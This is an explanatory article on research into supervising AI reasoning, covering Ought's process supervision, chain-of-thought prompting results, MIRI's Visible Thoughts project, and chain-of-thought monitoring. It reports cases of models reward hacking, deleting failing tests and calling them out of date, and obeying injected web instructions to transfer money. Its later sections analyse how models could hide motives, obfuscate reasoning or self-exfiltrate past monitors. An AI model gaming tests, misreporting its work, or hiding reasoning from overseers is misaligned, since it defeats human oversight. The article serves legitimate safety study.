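Reppert and colleagues measured accuracy on papers they had held back during development:

| Task | Test items | Starting program | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment have? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
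| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

For the last row, Ought ran the program developed for the medical trials on questions from QASPER, a public dataset. It did better than the starting program there too, so the gains were not limited to medicine.

The placebo result looks less impressive beside a simpler method. A few lines of code that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94% of the trials correctly, two fewer than the program with all its model calls. The word search scored only 10% on identifying what the placebo was, and Reppert and colleagues expected it to fail on vaguer questions, where papers use many different wordings. Filling the prompt with as much of the paper as would fit scored 69% on classifying the trials and 30% on identifying the placebo.

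Some of the gains also had little to do with splitting up the task. On the question of how well participants kept to the treatment, for example, the starting program made 64 errors, and in 51 of them it said the paper gave no information when it did. As with the placebos, the problem was the chosen paragraph. Ought replaced the ranking model with a test of the probability GPT-3 assigned to the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" after each paragraph, and kept every paragraph for which that probability was low enough. That raised accuracy from 53% to 61%. Adding worked examples by experts to the answering prompt raised it to 70%. The examples showed the model how much detail to include, and could have been added just as easily to a single large prompt. Further steps could also reduce accuracy, which fell to 54% on this question when Ought added one that reviewed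 the chosen paragraphs together and discarded some.

Reppert and colleagues said that breaking tasks into steps mostly helped the model cope with long texts. GPT-3 could take in only about 4,000 tokens, less than many papers contain, so it had to be given selected passages. This advantage shrinks as models become able to read more at once. Ought had argued for a different benefit, that people could check the reasoning on tasks without known answers. Every task in the paper had known answers, and the developers used such answers to decide what to change, so outcomes guided their supervision of the steps. They also didn't compare their programs with a system trained end to end on the same tasks, so the results don't show which approach performs better.

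Combining answers remained a weak point. Even when people supplied the correct paragraphs, the answering step correctly answered only 77% of the questions about adherence to treatment. Reppert and colleagues also cite a finding by Ofir Press and others that when a model had correctly answered every part of a compound question, it still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time.

The paper makes one strong point about faithfulness, which is that if one call writes the reasoning and another receives only that reasoning, the answer has to depend on it. In an ordinary chain of thought, nobody can verify that the model needed the reasoning to reach its answer. The step that looks for a placebo among the groups works this way, since it is never given the paper being analyzed. But the guarantee covers only what passes between calls, and in principle the model might remember a famous trial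 from its training data.

### Elicit

The tasks came from Elicit, a research assistant that Ought had been building since about 2021. A user typed in a research question, and Elicit found papers and filled in details about each one. It had around 20 ready-made questions, and users could add their own. Many users worked in biomedicine, psychology and experimental economics. Ought said that Elicit's architecture was based on supervising reasoning processes rather than outcomes, and that this was better for open-ended reasoning in the short run and for alignment in the long run.

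The version in use when Reppert and colleagues began was a modest example of this. It answered questions about papers with the two-step program they started from. They thought nearly all existing task breakdowns, including their own to some extent, were fairly simple, even those with hundreds of model calls. They hoped that models would eventually write, debug and adapt the breakdowns themselves, and that people would still be able, in principle, to understand how a task was solved.

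Elicit left Ought in 2023 and became a separate company. Ought's home page still lists the release of ICE and the *Primer* among its latest updates. Elicit showed that people would use a system built from inspectable steps, but not that such a system can handle the long-range forecasts and policy questions Ought had wanted one for.

### Right answers from wrong steps

In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind directly compared the two kinds of supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a model with 70 billion weights on GSM8K, a collection of word problems for schoolchildren, and measured two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems the model answers wrongly. The trace error rate is the share of *correctly answered* problems whose written solution contains at least one wrong step, as judged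 by people. They measured the two separately because software can easily filter out wrong answers, but a wrong step that leads to a right answer is hard to catch.

For outcome-based training, DeepMind had the model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those that ended in the right answer, whatever the steps. For process-based training, the model learned to imitate solutions written by people. In some versions, DeepMind used a second network, called a reward model, to score the solutions, and used the scores to choose which one to submit. It trained one reward model on whether each solution ended in the right answer and another on human judgments of each step.

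| Training | How the submitted solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

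The first two rows differ little in final answers, but the model trained on right answers made a wrong step in about a fifth (19.8%) of the problems it got right, compared with about a ninth for the other model. This is a mild case of what Ought worried about, since training on results left a fault that the results did not show. The trace figures are noisy, however. DeepMind had people check 200 solutions for each model, and they often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree on a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

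Surprisingly, the reward model trained only on final answers gave scores that agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with whether the answer was right. This is probably because a wrong step in school arithmetic rarely leads to the right number, so a network that learns to predict right answers also learns to recognise sound steps. Uesato and colleagues warned that the effect might be specific to this dataset. They also used this reward model for further training, with no human-written solutions except five examples in the prompt, and reduced the trace error to 5.5%.

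So outcome labels were quite effective in this experiment, and they took much less human work. Anyone with an answer key can produce them, whereas training the reward model on steps required people to find the first serious mistake in 1,560 solutions. But most of the tasks Ought cared about have no answer key. The experiment also differed from Ought's programs because a single model wrote the whole solution and could see all of it, so even correct steps might not have been faithful.

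Later work was more favourable to supervising steps. In 2023, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* repeated the comparison on MATH, a dataset of harder problems, and found that feedback on each step led to significantly better performance, even when judged by final answers. This result removes one reason to expect a trade-off between readable reasoning and accuracy, at least in mathematics, where people can judge fairly confidently whether a step is right.

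The term also came to cover a somewhat different idea. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, took up process-based supervision from Ought's post. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a July 2023 post, describes his version as a modest way to avoid accidentally rewarding an AI for dangerous behaviour. A January 2025 update to that post gives it a newer name, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", or MONA. An overseer approves or rejects each action with its later effects in mind, and training never rewards the system for the eventual outcome. Ought's argument about gaming the final score also supports MONA, but MONA does not require a system made of small, readable parts.

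## How were language models brought to write out their reasoning?

Ought's programs made a separate model call for every step. Having the model write all its steps in one response takes fewer calls, and between 2020 and 2022 several groups found ways to make models do this. Most of them wanted more correct answers, but MIRI, which tried the most laborious method, wanted the written reasoning itself.

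### Why does writing help?

A Transformer computes each token in a series of layers. The first layer processes the text so far, each later layer processes the results of the one before it, and the network uses the last layer's results to give a probability for each possible next token. A single layer can do many things at once, but when each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the steps have to happen in successive layers. A long calculation of this kind can need more layers than the network has.

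Suppose a network has 100 layers and an addition takes ten of them. The network can then do at most ten additions in a row before it has to produce a token. If it writes down each sum, the sum becomes part of the input, and all 100 layers are available for the next addition. The network can also use internal values it computed for earlier tokens, but these pass only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token.

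Nye and colleagues hoped that writing out partial results would also stop small errors from growing. A partial result stored only as internal numbers can be slightly off, and later steps may increase the error, but a written digit such as 7 has an exact value.

Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference by asking a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt began with a sample question about tennis balls. When the sample answer was only a number, the model answered 27. When the sample answer included its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Because it had already written the 3, it had only one addition left to do.

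Two operations would hardly use up a large network's layers, so a shortage of layers is probably not the whole explanation. Models of the time were also better at doing one step than several at once.

### From AI Dungeon to the scratchpad

Hobbyists were the first to notice the effect in GPT-3. The model got most multiplications wrong when asked for the result directly. In July 2020, early users of GPT-3 and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on it, found that they could get the right answer by inventing a character and having the player talk that character through the problem step by step.

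*You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried something similar with a dialogue about recursion. The title echoes Christiano's amplification, and a reader suggested extending the approach by having GPT-3 write code for the algorithm it had just carried out in conversation. One participant in the discussion said that finding the right prompts was so hard that they had almost quit several times.

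In 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell showed that GPT-3 would work through a simple arithmetic problem if its answer began "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". They didn't measure how often this worked. Other researchers had been training models to write out solutions to word problems since at least 2017, but people had to write large numbers of solutions for the models to learn from.

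Nye and colleagues could use software to write out the steps of an addition or a computer program. They trained models of up to a billion weights on 100,000 additions of numbers with one to eight digits. Models that learned only the sums failed at every size, but above a certain size, models that also learned to write out the carrying could add. These models also had some success with nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any in their training, and larger models did better.

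In another experiment, a model with 137 billion weights predicted what short Python programs would return. Its scratchpad was a trace, which lists each line of code as it runs and the value of every variable afterwards. One of the programs doubles a number twice, so for an input of 8 the trace shows 16 and then 32. With three sample traces in the prompt, the model got 26.5% of the programs right, compared with 11% when it answered directly.

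Nye and colleagues got the higher figure only after changing the scoring. Under the original rule, the model scored roughly zero, but the traces showed that it often reached the right value and stored it under the wrong variable name. Someone who saw the scores but not the steps would have concluded that the model couldn't follow a program at all. Nye and colleagues also said they found it useful to read the scratchpads for common errors and then revise the format.

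Scratchpads did not always help. When trained on only 374 programming tasks written by people, the model solved 5% of the test tasks with a scratchpad and 10% without. Adding programs the model had generated to the training data significantly improved its results with a scratchpad but worsened them without one.

### Eight examples in a prompt

Wei and colleagues used no further training. They wrote eight sample problems with their reasoning and put them at the start of the prompt. On the school word problems of GSM8K, this raised GPT-3's accuracy from 15.6% to 46.9%, and that of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The best earlier result was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained for these problems and combined with a second network to check its solutions.

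To find out which part of the reasoning was responsible, Wei and colleagues changed the sample answers. These are the results for LaMDA, another Google model:

| What each sample answer contained | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 6.5% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1% |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3% |

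The dots tested whether the model just needed more computation. The model wrote as many dots as the equation would have had characters, which gave the network more runs before it had to answer, but this made no difference. That fits the argument about layers, because a dot is the same whatever the network has worked out and so can't carry a result back to the first layer. Putting the reasoning after the answer made no difference either, so the examples did more than remind the model of relevant knowledge. The gain depended on having the steps in the text before the answer.

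Writing an equation helped on easier problems, but GSM8K questions were too involved to turn into an equation in one step. When asked how many points a ping-pong player scores in total if he scores 4 in his first 20 minutes and 25% more in his next 20, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. When it reasoned in sentences, it worked out that he scored 5 in the second period and 9 in total.

The method worked only with very large models. Small ones wrote fluent nonsense and often scored lower than without it. The method also helped only when problems were hard enough. GPT-3's accuracy fell slightly, from 90.9% to 88.8%, on problems that take one operation, but rose from 33.8% to 91.7% on MultiArith, a set of problems that take several. Success also depended partly on who wrote the examples. When Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them failed to write a prompt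 that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

### What did they claim about interpretability?

Wei and colleagues listed an "interpretable window" into the model's behavior, which they carefully qualified, as one of four attractive properties of chain-of-thought prompting. An appendix compares their work with research on natural-language explanations, which is mainly meant to make networks easier to interpret. They wanted models to break problems into steps, and interpretability was "just a side effect". They left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'".

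Written reasoning was also supposed to help with debugging, and the paper's examples support this. One problem asks how many six-inch pieces someone can cut from a four-foot wire. A smaller version of PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. A reader can see that the model did not convert feet to inches. The full-size PaLM made the conversion and answered 8. Ordinary software can also redo the arithmetic in written equations, which raised PaLM's score on GSM8K to 58.6%.

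Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's solutions that ended in the right answer and found the reasoning correct in all but one or two (the main text and the appendix give different counts). One exception was a problem about 36 penguins, of which a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model calculated that each of these groups has 12 penguins, then gave 12 as the number left without subtracting. The answer was right because the remaining third also happens to be 12.

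Wei and colleagues attributed the low number of right answers reached through bad reasoning to the kind of question, since it is hard to arrive at the right number by accident. Models were much more likely to do this with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Even a perfect score on this check would have shown only that the text was good mathematics, and other tests were needed to tell whether it faithfully described how the model reached its answer.

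### "Let's think step by step"

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the eight examples were unnecessary. Their method calls the model twice:

1. The prompt contains the question and the opening words of an answer, "Let's think step by step." The model continues from there.
2. Code adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to everything written so far, and the model completes it.

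On GSM8K, this raised a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples did better, at 48.7%, but eight examples without reasoning reached only 15.6%. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 different phrases on MultiArith, including the one from Reynolds and McDonell:

| Opening words | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
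| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| None | 17.7% |

Any prompt that made a model start writing out steps was useful, even the single word "First". The model must have learned to write such steps in ordinary training, since the prompt didn't show it any. This was convenient for overseers because anyone could get readable reasoning from an existing model without preparing examples for each task.

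Some of the gains from writing out steps are smaller than they look. When GPT-3 was asked directly whether a coin was heads up after several people may have flipped it, it was right 12.8% of the time, far below chance, apparently because its replies often didn't fit the expected format. A slightly different request for the answer raised this to 53.8%. With written steps, GPT-3 scored around 90% under both requests, still a large gain. Written steps didn't improve accuracy on common-sense questions, and on one set it fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

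The reasoning in these failures is often sensible. One question was where a well-used toy car is likely to be, with "child's room" and "house" among the possible answers. The model wrote that the car would be in a child's room, that a child's room would be in a house, and that the answer was therefore "house". The expected answer was "child's room". On arithmetic, the model sometimes reached the right number, then kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one. If such errors arose in the written reasoning, a reader can find them in seconds.

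Another improvement makes the written reasoning less useful to read. The model writes many solutions to the same problem, and code picks the most common answer. This raises PaLM's score on GSM8K, without examples in the prompt, from 43.0% to 70.1%. But the answer no longer has a single chain of thought behind it, since the solutions that agree on it may have reached it in different ways.

### Making the answer depend on the steps

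In a chain of thought, the model can see the question while it writes every step, and nothing prevents it from settling on an answer early. In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) of DeepMind wrote that the method fell somewhere between reasoning that produces an answer and an explanation made up afterwards. They tested language models on 50 tasks involving logic and found them fairly good at drawing one conclusion from a couple of facts, but poor at finding the relevant facts in a longer text and at chaining several conclusions together.

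They therefore gave the two jobs to separate calls. The selection step sees the question and a list of facts, and chooses a few of the facts. The inference step sees only the chosen facts, without the question, and writes one new fact that follows from them. Suppose the list states, among other things, that Greg is a lion, Brian is a lion and Brian is white, and the question is what colour Greg is:

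1. Selection chooses "Brian is a lion" and "Brian is white".
2. Inference concludes that lions are white, and code adds this to the list.
3. Selection chooses the new rule and "Greg is a lion".
4. Inference concludes that Greg is white, which is the answer.

When the model could write out facts freely in the selection step, the facts were often made up. To prevent this, code has the model assign a probability to each fact on the list, selects the most probable one, and repeats the process to select the next.

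The inference step can't jump to the answer because its input doesn't include the question. Reppert and colleagues later pointed out the same guarantee in Ought's programs. Creswell and colleagues called the resulting record of steps *causal* because each step depends on the one before. An overseer can replace a false conclusion and rerun the remaining steps.

The guarantee does not cover the selection step, which has access to the question and is as opaque as any other use of the model. If the list also mentions a green lion, the record shows that the answer is based on Brian, but not why the model chose Brian over the green lion. A model biased towards an answer could choose facts that support it.

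Averaged over ten tasks, a model with 7 billion weights scored 58.8% with this method, 41.3% with a chain of thought and 2.9% when it answered directly. A model 40 times as large scored only 44.0% with a chain of thought. The 2.9% is misleading because answers had to match the expected wording exactly. The same small model scored 57.3% when it picked from a list of possible answers, although guessing is also more successful there. The comparison with chain of thought is fairer because the model had to write its answers in full with both methods.

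Creswell and colleagues also trained the two steps on logic puzzles. Inference was over 99% accurate after 300 rounds of training. Selection took 40,000 rounds and was still less accurate, because choosing the first facts in a long proof requires planning. Ought's programs had the same difficulty choosing paragraphs. The method also requires the list to contain everything needed to answer the question, and few real problems come with such a list.

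### The Visible Thoughts Project

MIRI chose text adventures for its project partly because English paragraphs were among the things language models produced best. Another reason was that a reasonably introspective author can explain why they would continue a story in a particular way, while people find it hard to explain their choices in many other skills.

MIRI asked writers for "runs", complete adventures with the dungeon master's thoughts written out at every step. Some of the thoughts were about events in the imaginary world, and others were about the story as a story. MIRI's guide for writers illustrated the difference with Sherlock Holmes. Dr Watson would say that he and Holmes met the thief in the alley because the thief was on his way back from the pub, while Arthur Conan Doyle would say that his characters were stuck and he needed to give them a clue.

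Other thoughts record facts for later. In one example from the guide, a centaur asks the hero for his name, and the player types a false one. The dungeon master's earlier notes give the name as Jack, so the thoughts describe the reply as an attempt to hide his real name. A model without notes might just start using the new name.

MIRI guessed that it would need about 100 runs, each taking a skilled author about two months. It estimated the total at 30 million words and about 20 years of work. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and another $1 million to whoever showed they could produce 100 more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, or people he chose would decide which runs were good enough. MIRI had made the project public partly because its private attempt was moving too slowly. It also hoped the prizes would attract someone who could manage large projects, because it considered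 such people its main shortage.

Once it had the runs, MIRI planned to retrain a model such as GPT-3 to work in two modes. In the first, the model would predict the human author's next thought from the recent history of the adventure, including earlier thoughts. In the second, it would predict the next passage of story from that history and the new thought. MIRI thought that GPT-3 might be unable to use the data at all, but that GPT-4 or a later model might succeed.

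### Would the thoughts explain the story?

Several readers of the announcement had doubts. One argued that a model's predictions of human thoughts would reveal nothing about how it predicts the story, because it could produce the two by unrelated mechanisms. The same reader noted that the computation in Ought's work depends on the answers to subquestions, while the thoughts in MIRI's project might be an annotation that nobody checks for relevance. Another reader worried that people would take sensible-sounding thoughts as a sign that the model understood common sense or physics when it did not.

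One reply was that a thought written after a passage is a rationalisation of it, but a thought written first is available to the model as it writes the passage. This shows only that the thought could influence the passage. The better reply cited MIRI's plan to test the thoughts by editing them. If someone deletes a zombie from the thoughts and a fire mage in the story still runs into one, the thoughts aren't determining that part of the story.

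Passing this test would answer the objection that the mechanisms are unrelated, but the story could still be influenced by things the thoughts never mention. The mode that writes the story reads the whole recent history, not just the latest thought, so it could take an idea straight from an earlier passage. The second step in selection-inference has no such access. MIRI's guide also told writers that they needn't account for every detail. In its centaur example, the thoughts decide only that a magical creature will appear, and the passage itself makes it a centaur. A model that learned from such runs would, by design, make some choices without mentioning them in its thoughts. This is harmless for small details, but MIRI's announcement describes no way to ensure that only small details are left out.

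The two people who wrote MIRI's sample run took turns, so that the person who wrote a thought never wrote the passage that followed. This was a good check on the thoughts, because the other person noticed at once if one left out something important. Runs written this way should also encourage a model to use the thoughts, since they contain much of what it needs to predict the next passage.

Another reader worried that making the model write a thought first would limit how complex the story could be. The reply was that a thought is meant to narrow the possibilities. Deciding to write a realist novel about 15th-century France rules out many stories, but the remaining ones can be as complex as any.

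### What MIRI received

The most practical objection was to the length of the runs. Language models of the time could take in about 2,000 tokens, and a run would fill some 600 pages, so no model could see more than a tiny part of it at once. The reader who raised this wanted many short adventures by many people, which would also add variety and reduce the loss if somebody dropped out. MIRI's side replied that long stories are easier to write per page, because an author who has to finish in 100 steps needs a carefully planned plot, but that MIRI would gladly pay for shorter runs in proportion if anyone could write good ones.

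In January 2022, MIRI received the first partial run that met its standard. It had 266 steps, for which its team earned $5,320 at $20 a step. The same month, Wei and colleagues showed that a large model would write out its reasoning after seeing eight examples, and someone posted a link to their paper under MIRI's announcement. Their problems were much simpler than planning a story, and they did not test whether editing a step changed the answer. Still, their result made it hard to argue that a model must have 30 million words of human thoughts to learn from before it will write out its reasoning.

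By March 2023, MIRI had withdrawn the $20,000 prizes and was paying new writers $10 a step. At about 300 words a step, this is roughly three cents a word, around half of what one commenter said most publications pay at the low end. MIRI stopped recruiting writers on 12 October 2023. Its announcement now carries a notice, dated 31 May 2024, that the project has shut down. The guide for writers has the same notice with the year 2023, but it appears below the October 2023 notice about recruitment, so the year must be a mistake. Neither shutdown notice gives a reason or mentions any attempt to train a model on the runs and change its thoughts.

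## How was externalized reasoning oversight supposed to work?

In an August 2022 post, Tamera Lanham proposed forcing a language model to think out loud and using the reasoning "as a channel for oversight". She called this externalized reasoning oversight, and was then working on language models in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. A short prompt could already make a large model write out its reasoning, so Lanham asked what else would have to be true before people could supervise a model by reading that text.

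Lanham mainly wanted to catch models that reason their way to deceiving people or seeking power. Such a model might conclude that gaining resources and preventing changes to its goals would help it achieve whatever it is trying to achieve. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals because they are useful for almost any final goal. A model that reasons this way might behave well for as long as that is useful to it, so its reasoning might reveal the problem when its outputs wouldn't.

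Externalized reasoning oversight would need tests of whether a model's reasoning is authentic, models that pass those tests, and a way to monitor the reasoning and act on it. Lanham thought researchers could start on all three at once with the models then available.

### Changing the text to see whether it matters

Lanham admitted that her notion of authenticity was still vague. She wanted it to cover everything needed to trust that disapproved reasoning would always be detected. Authenticity in this sense is broader than faithfulness, because a model could base its answer on the steps it wrote and still word one of them so that an overseer misreads it.

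Suppose someone asks a model for the price of three $14 tickets with $5 off the total. The model writes that 3 × 14 = 42 and 42 − 5 = 37, and answers 37. An overseer who reads this can check that the working is correct, but not that the model used it. Lanham pointed out that an overseer can also edit the reasoning, as MIRI had planned to do with the thoughts in its adventures. Here, the overseer could change 42 to 52, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the model answers 47, it was using the written number. If it still answers 37, the answer came at least partly from something other than that number.

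Engineers can run the same kind of experiment on a network's internal values, and one participant in the discussion of the post suggested corrupting both the text and the internal values. Text has the advantage that the overseer knows what a change means, whereas someone who alters an internal value usually doesn't know what it stood for and so can't say what the model should do next.

The test can mislead in both directions. A careful model might notice that 3 × 14 isn't 52 and correct it, which looks the same as ignoring the text. A model can also pass the test while leaving out something that influenced its answer. Suppose it recommends a job applicant and writes that she has ten years of experience. If changing ten to one changes the recommendation, the model was using what it wrote, but her name may also have influenced it, even though the model never mentioned it.

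Lanham kept her list of test ideas in a separate document, and readers had to correct its web address by hand. She didn't want automated programs to copy the list into a later model's training data, presumably because a model that knew the tests might learn to get around them. One reader thought it might already be too late to prevent this, and suggested adding a canary string, a unique run of characters that developers can search for to remove such documents from their training data.

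Lanham wrote that the tests gave only qualitative evidence and that even all of them together were far from foolproof. She had hardly begun to work out what it means for a model to be "actually using" its reasoning, or for a step to be necessary. She thought better tests might come from a procedure that the Alignment Research Center had used on a related problem. In that procedure, one person proposes a method and another tries to describe a model that would defeat it. Lanham then joined Anthropic, where she and others ran tests like these on a real model and published the results in 2023.

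### Making a model depend on what it writes

A good test might only show that existing models fail it, so Lanham also looked for ways to build models whose reasoning would be authentic. Her simplest idea was to use a smaller network, possibly one with fewer layers. A network with fewer layers has to do more of its reasoning in the text and has less capacity to work out how to evade a test.

A shallower network is also weaker, other things being equal. Lanham hoped the written steps would make up for the lost layers. If they didn't, she said, this approach alone would not be competitive. She wanted authentic models to be good enough to use instead of ordinary ones.

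Her other idea adapted an earlier method for keeping particular information out of a network's internal values. It uses a second network, the adversary:

1. The model starts to reason in text about a question.
2. Before it has finished, the adversary looks at the model's internal values and tries to work out the final answer.
3. Training improves the adversary's guesses. It also adjusts the model so that the guesses fail.

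A model that settles on an answer early and then writes a justification must be storing that answer somewhere, and the adversary would learn to find it. Training would therefore discourage the model from settling on an answer before its written reasoning reaches one.

Lanham called this far from a complete solution, and some difficulties are easy to see. The internal values also contain the question, so if the question is easy, the adversary can solve it itself and will succeed whatever the model does. The model might also learn to store its answer in a form that this adversary can't read. And the method targets only early answers. A model that wanted more power could keep that motive out of its text without having decided on an answer.

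Few people seem to have taken up this part of the proposal. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a later post with a similar aim, observes that many researchers work on unfaithful reasoning and on the case against training the reasoning directly, but that comparatively few try to prevent a move to "neuralese", reasoning that a network does in its internal values instead of in words.

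### Blocking an action or training the reasoner

Lanham saw two ways to use authentic reasoning. One was to have automated tools scan it in real time, before the system acts on its answer. If the tools found deception or an attempt to gain power, they would block the action and raise an alarm. She thought these tools could be simpler than the system they monitored.

Developers could also train the model to reason acceptably, by having people rate its reasoning and making highly rated reasoning more likely. Lanham thought this might be necessary if ordinary training often produced reasoning that people disapproved of, because a filter that blocked most of what the model did would make the product unusable.

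Training is riskier than filtering because a rater can't tell whether the model has stopped considering a bad action or has learned to give an acceptable reason for it. Suppose a programming agent can't get its code to pass a set of tests and writes that it could just delete them. A filter stops the deletion without changing the model, so the next time the model has this idea, it will probably write it down again. If a rater marks the reasoning down instead, training changes the model's weights, and two changes would earn a better rating. The model could stop considering the deletion, or it could delete the tests after writing that they were out of date.

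Lanham described this as optimizing against an interpretability technique, and warned that it could push a model to obfuscate its reasoning or hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Researchers later tested this concern. Filtering puts much less pressure on the model, but still a little, because developers who discard every flagged model and release the first one that passes are also selecting for models that don't write down the reasoning that would get them flagged.

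### Ought's version of the same aim

Ought replied in the comments that it strongly agreed with the direction, which it found similar to its own bet on supervising process. It defined authentic reasoning more tightly, as reasoning that is human-readable, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion. It also wanted results at least as good as those of systems trained end to end.

Ought thought the main difference between its approach and Lanham's was that its own avoided end-to-end optimization of the reasoning, while Lanham left that open. Ought wanted authenticity to come from factored cognition, because giving each step its own context enforces completeness and causal responsibility. It also expected its approach to handle more complex tasks, because a chain of thought can only grow at the end. Ought showed its trace of the question about placebos as an example of tools for overseeing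 such reasoning.

A reader asked Lanham what would stop a model from rationalising, as people do even in private thought. She replied that her tests should ideally catch reasoning that wasn't responsible for the conclusion, and that selection-inference might make long chains of motivated reasoning less likely because it uses separate calls to the model.

Ought's design gives a stronger guarantee, but someone has to work out the steps for each kind of task. Lanham's proposal applies to any model that writes its reasoning in one piece, as models already did by default. She later said this was much of its appeal. By then she was more worried that another technique would replace the chain of thought, but she still thought the research was worth doing in case models kept using it. They did for the next few years, and developers mostly ended up monitoring single models with long chains of thought.

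### Harm that the system never thinks about

John Wentworth, who had called factored cognition hopeless, raised a problem that authenticity wouldn't solve. People have driven many species to extinction, and he guessed that in over 99% of cases they weren't trying to. They cut down a forest or sprayed a pesticide for some other reason, and the species died because nobody was trying to keep it alive. He expected the same of a powerful AI system. It might design a fusion generator whose side effects kill people, without ever thinking about killing anyone.

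An overseer who reads every word of that reasoning finds nothing to object to. To flag the danger, the overseer would have to predict the consequences of a very complicated plan without any help from the text. Developers could tell the system to consider whether its plans will kill many people, but Wentworth thought this addressed only one problem, because people value countless other things and nobody will think of all the right questions in advance.

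Lanham accepted most of this. Her aim was to catch reasoning that people would disapprove of, and Wentworth's scenario didn't seem to involve any. She said she was trying to deal with one particularly pernicious way AI could fail, and that many others would remain even if her research were wildly successful. Authentic reasoning might also help with other dangers, but the proposal wasn't designed for that.

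One reader suggested extending the method by having many models, trained and prompted differently, look for harmful side effects in each other's plans. They would all have to reason and communicate in text, which should make it hard for them to conspire. Wentworth replied that asking an AI which questions to ask is equivalent to asking it what to do, and that this works only if its values are already right. Another reader thought that a model trained on enough cases where it ought to consider human welfare might eventually care about people in general, but Wentworth gave that about a 10% chance.

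His objection limits what the proposal can promise, but an overseer can still catch some harmful plans by reading them. For example, an ecologist who reads a plan to spray a new pesticide over a wetland can see the likely harm to birds before anyone acts, even if the plan contains no ill will. Few plans would be that easy to judge, and the difficulty grows with the gap between what the system knows and what its overseers know.

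### Is testing authenticity any easier than interpretability?

Another reader doubted that the proposal had made the problem smaller. To confirm that the text reflects all of a model's thinking, a researcher would have to know what the model is thinking, which is the whole problem of interpretability. The reader compared this to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when a different answer would earn a better rating. Nobody had solved that problem, so verifying authenticity, the first step of the plan, might also be the hardest.

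It is true that editing the text cannot guarantee that the model wrote down all its reasoning, because the edits only test what is in the text. Lanham told the reader who had asked about rationalising that if the tests failed to detect false reasoning, the way developers had built, trained or prompted the model might still give some assurance. That is weaker than verification, but an overseer with a few imperfect tests and a model designed to depend on its written reasoning knows more than one with only the outputs.

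If researchers knew in advance when a model needs to write text to reach its answer, they could expect that text to contain some of the reasoning without checking each case.

### When a model has to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) made that argument central to the case for monitoring. This is the paper that called the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and Saxe and Shlegeris are among its 41 authors. By then most leading developers had reasoning models, which they train to write a long chain of thought before acting or answering. The training usually rewards the final result, not the chain of thought.

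A reasoning model's chain of thought is more informative than the text Lanham had to work with. When someone prompts an ordinary model to think step by step, the steps are part of its output, which training has shaped to look helpful and harmless. In a reasoning model trained only on results, nothing directly rewards the chain of thought for looking good. Korbak and colleagues observe that it can therefore contain things the model has learned not to show in its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

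They give two reasons to expect a monitor to find such things, and the first is necessity. It goes roughly like this:

1. The most serious harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of a company's computers unnoticed, probably take a lot of planning.
2. Long planning needs working memory, somewhere to keep a partial result while working on the next one.
3. In a Transformer, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens.
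4. Models learn to write from human text, so by default their tokens mean what a reader would take them to mean.

A monitor that reads the chain of thought should then see at least part of any such plan. The other reason is propensity, the tendency of models to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. In the studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, models cheating on a task wrote things like "Let's hack", and one misled by instructions planted on a web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. Nobody knows how much of the success of monitoring so far is due to propensity, which later models might lose.

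The argument from necessity is sounder, but each step has a gap. Some terrible actions take hardly any planning, and their number grows as people trust AI systems with more important jobs. For example, an agent that already controls a company's payments can send money to the wrong account in a single action. The third step shows that some reasoning must appear in the text, but not that the incriminating part must. A model could write a long, harmless-looking technical plan and leave out the motive behind it. The fourth step holds only if training doesn't give words new meanings.

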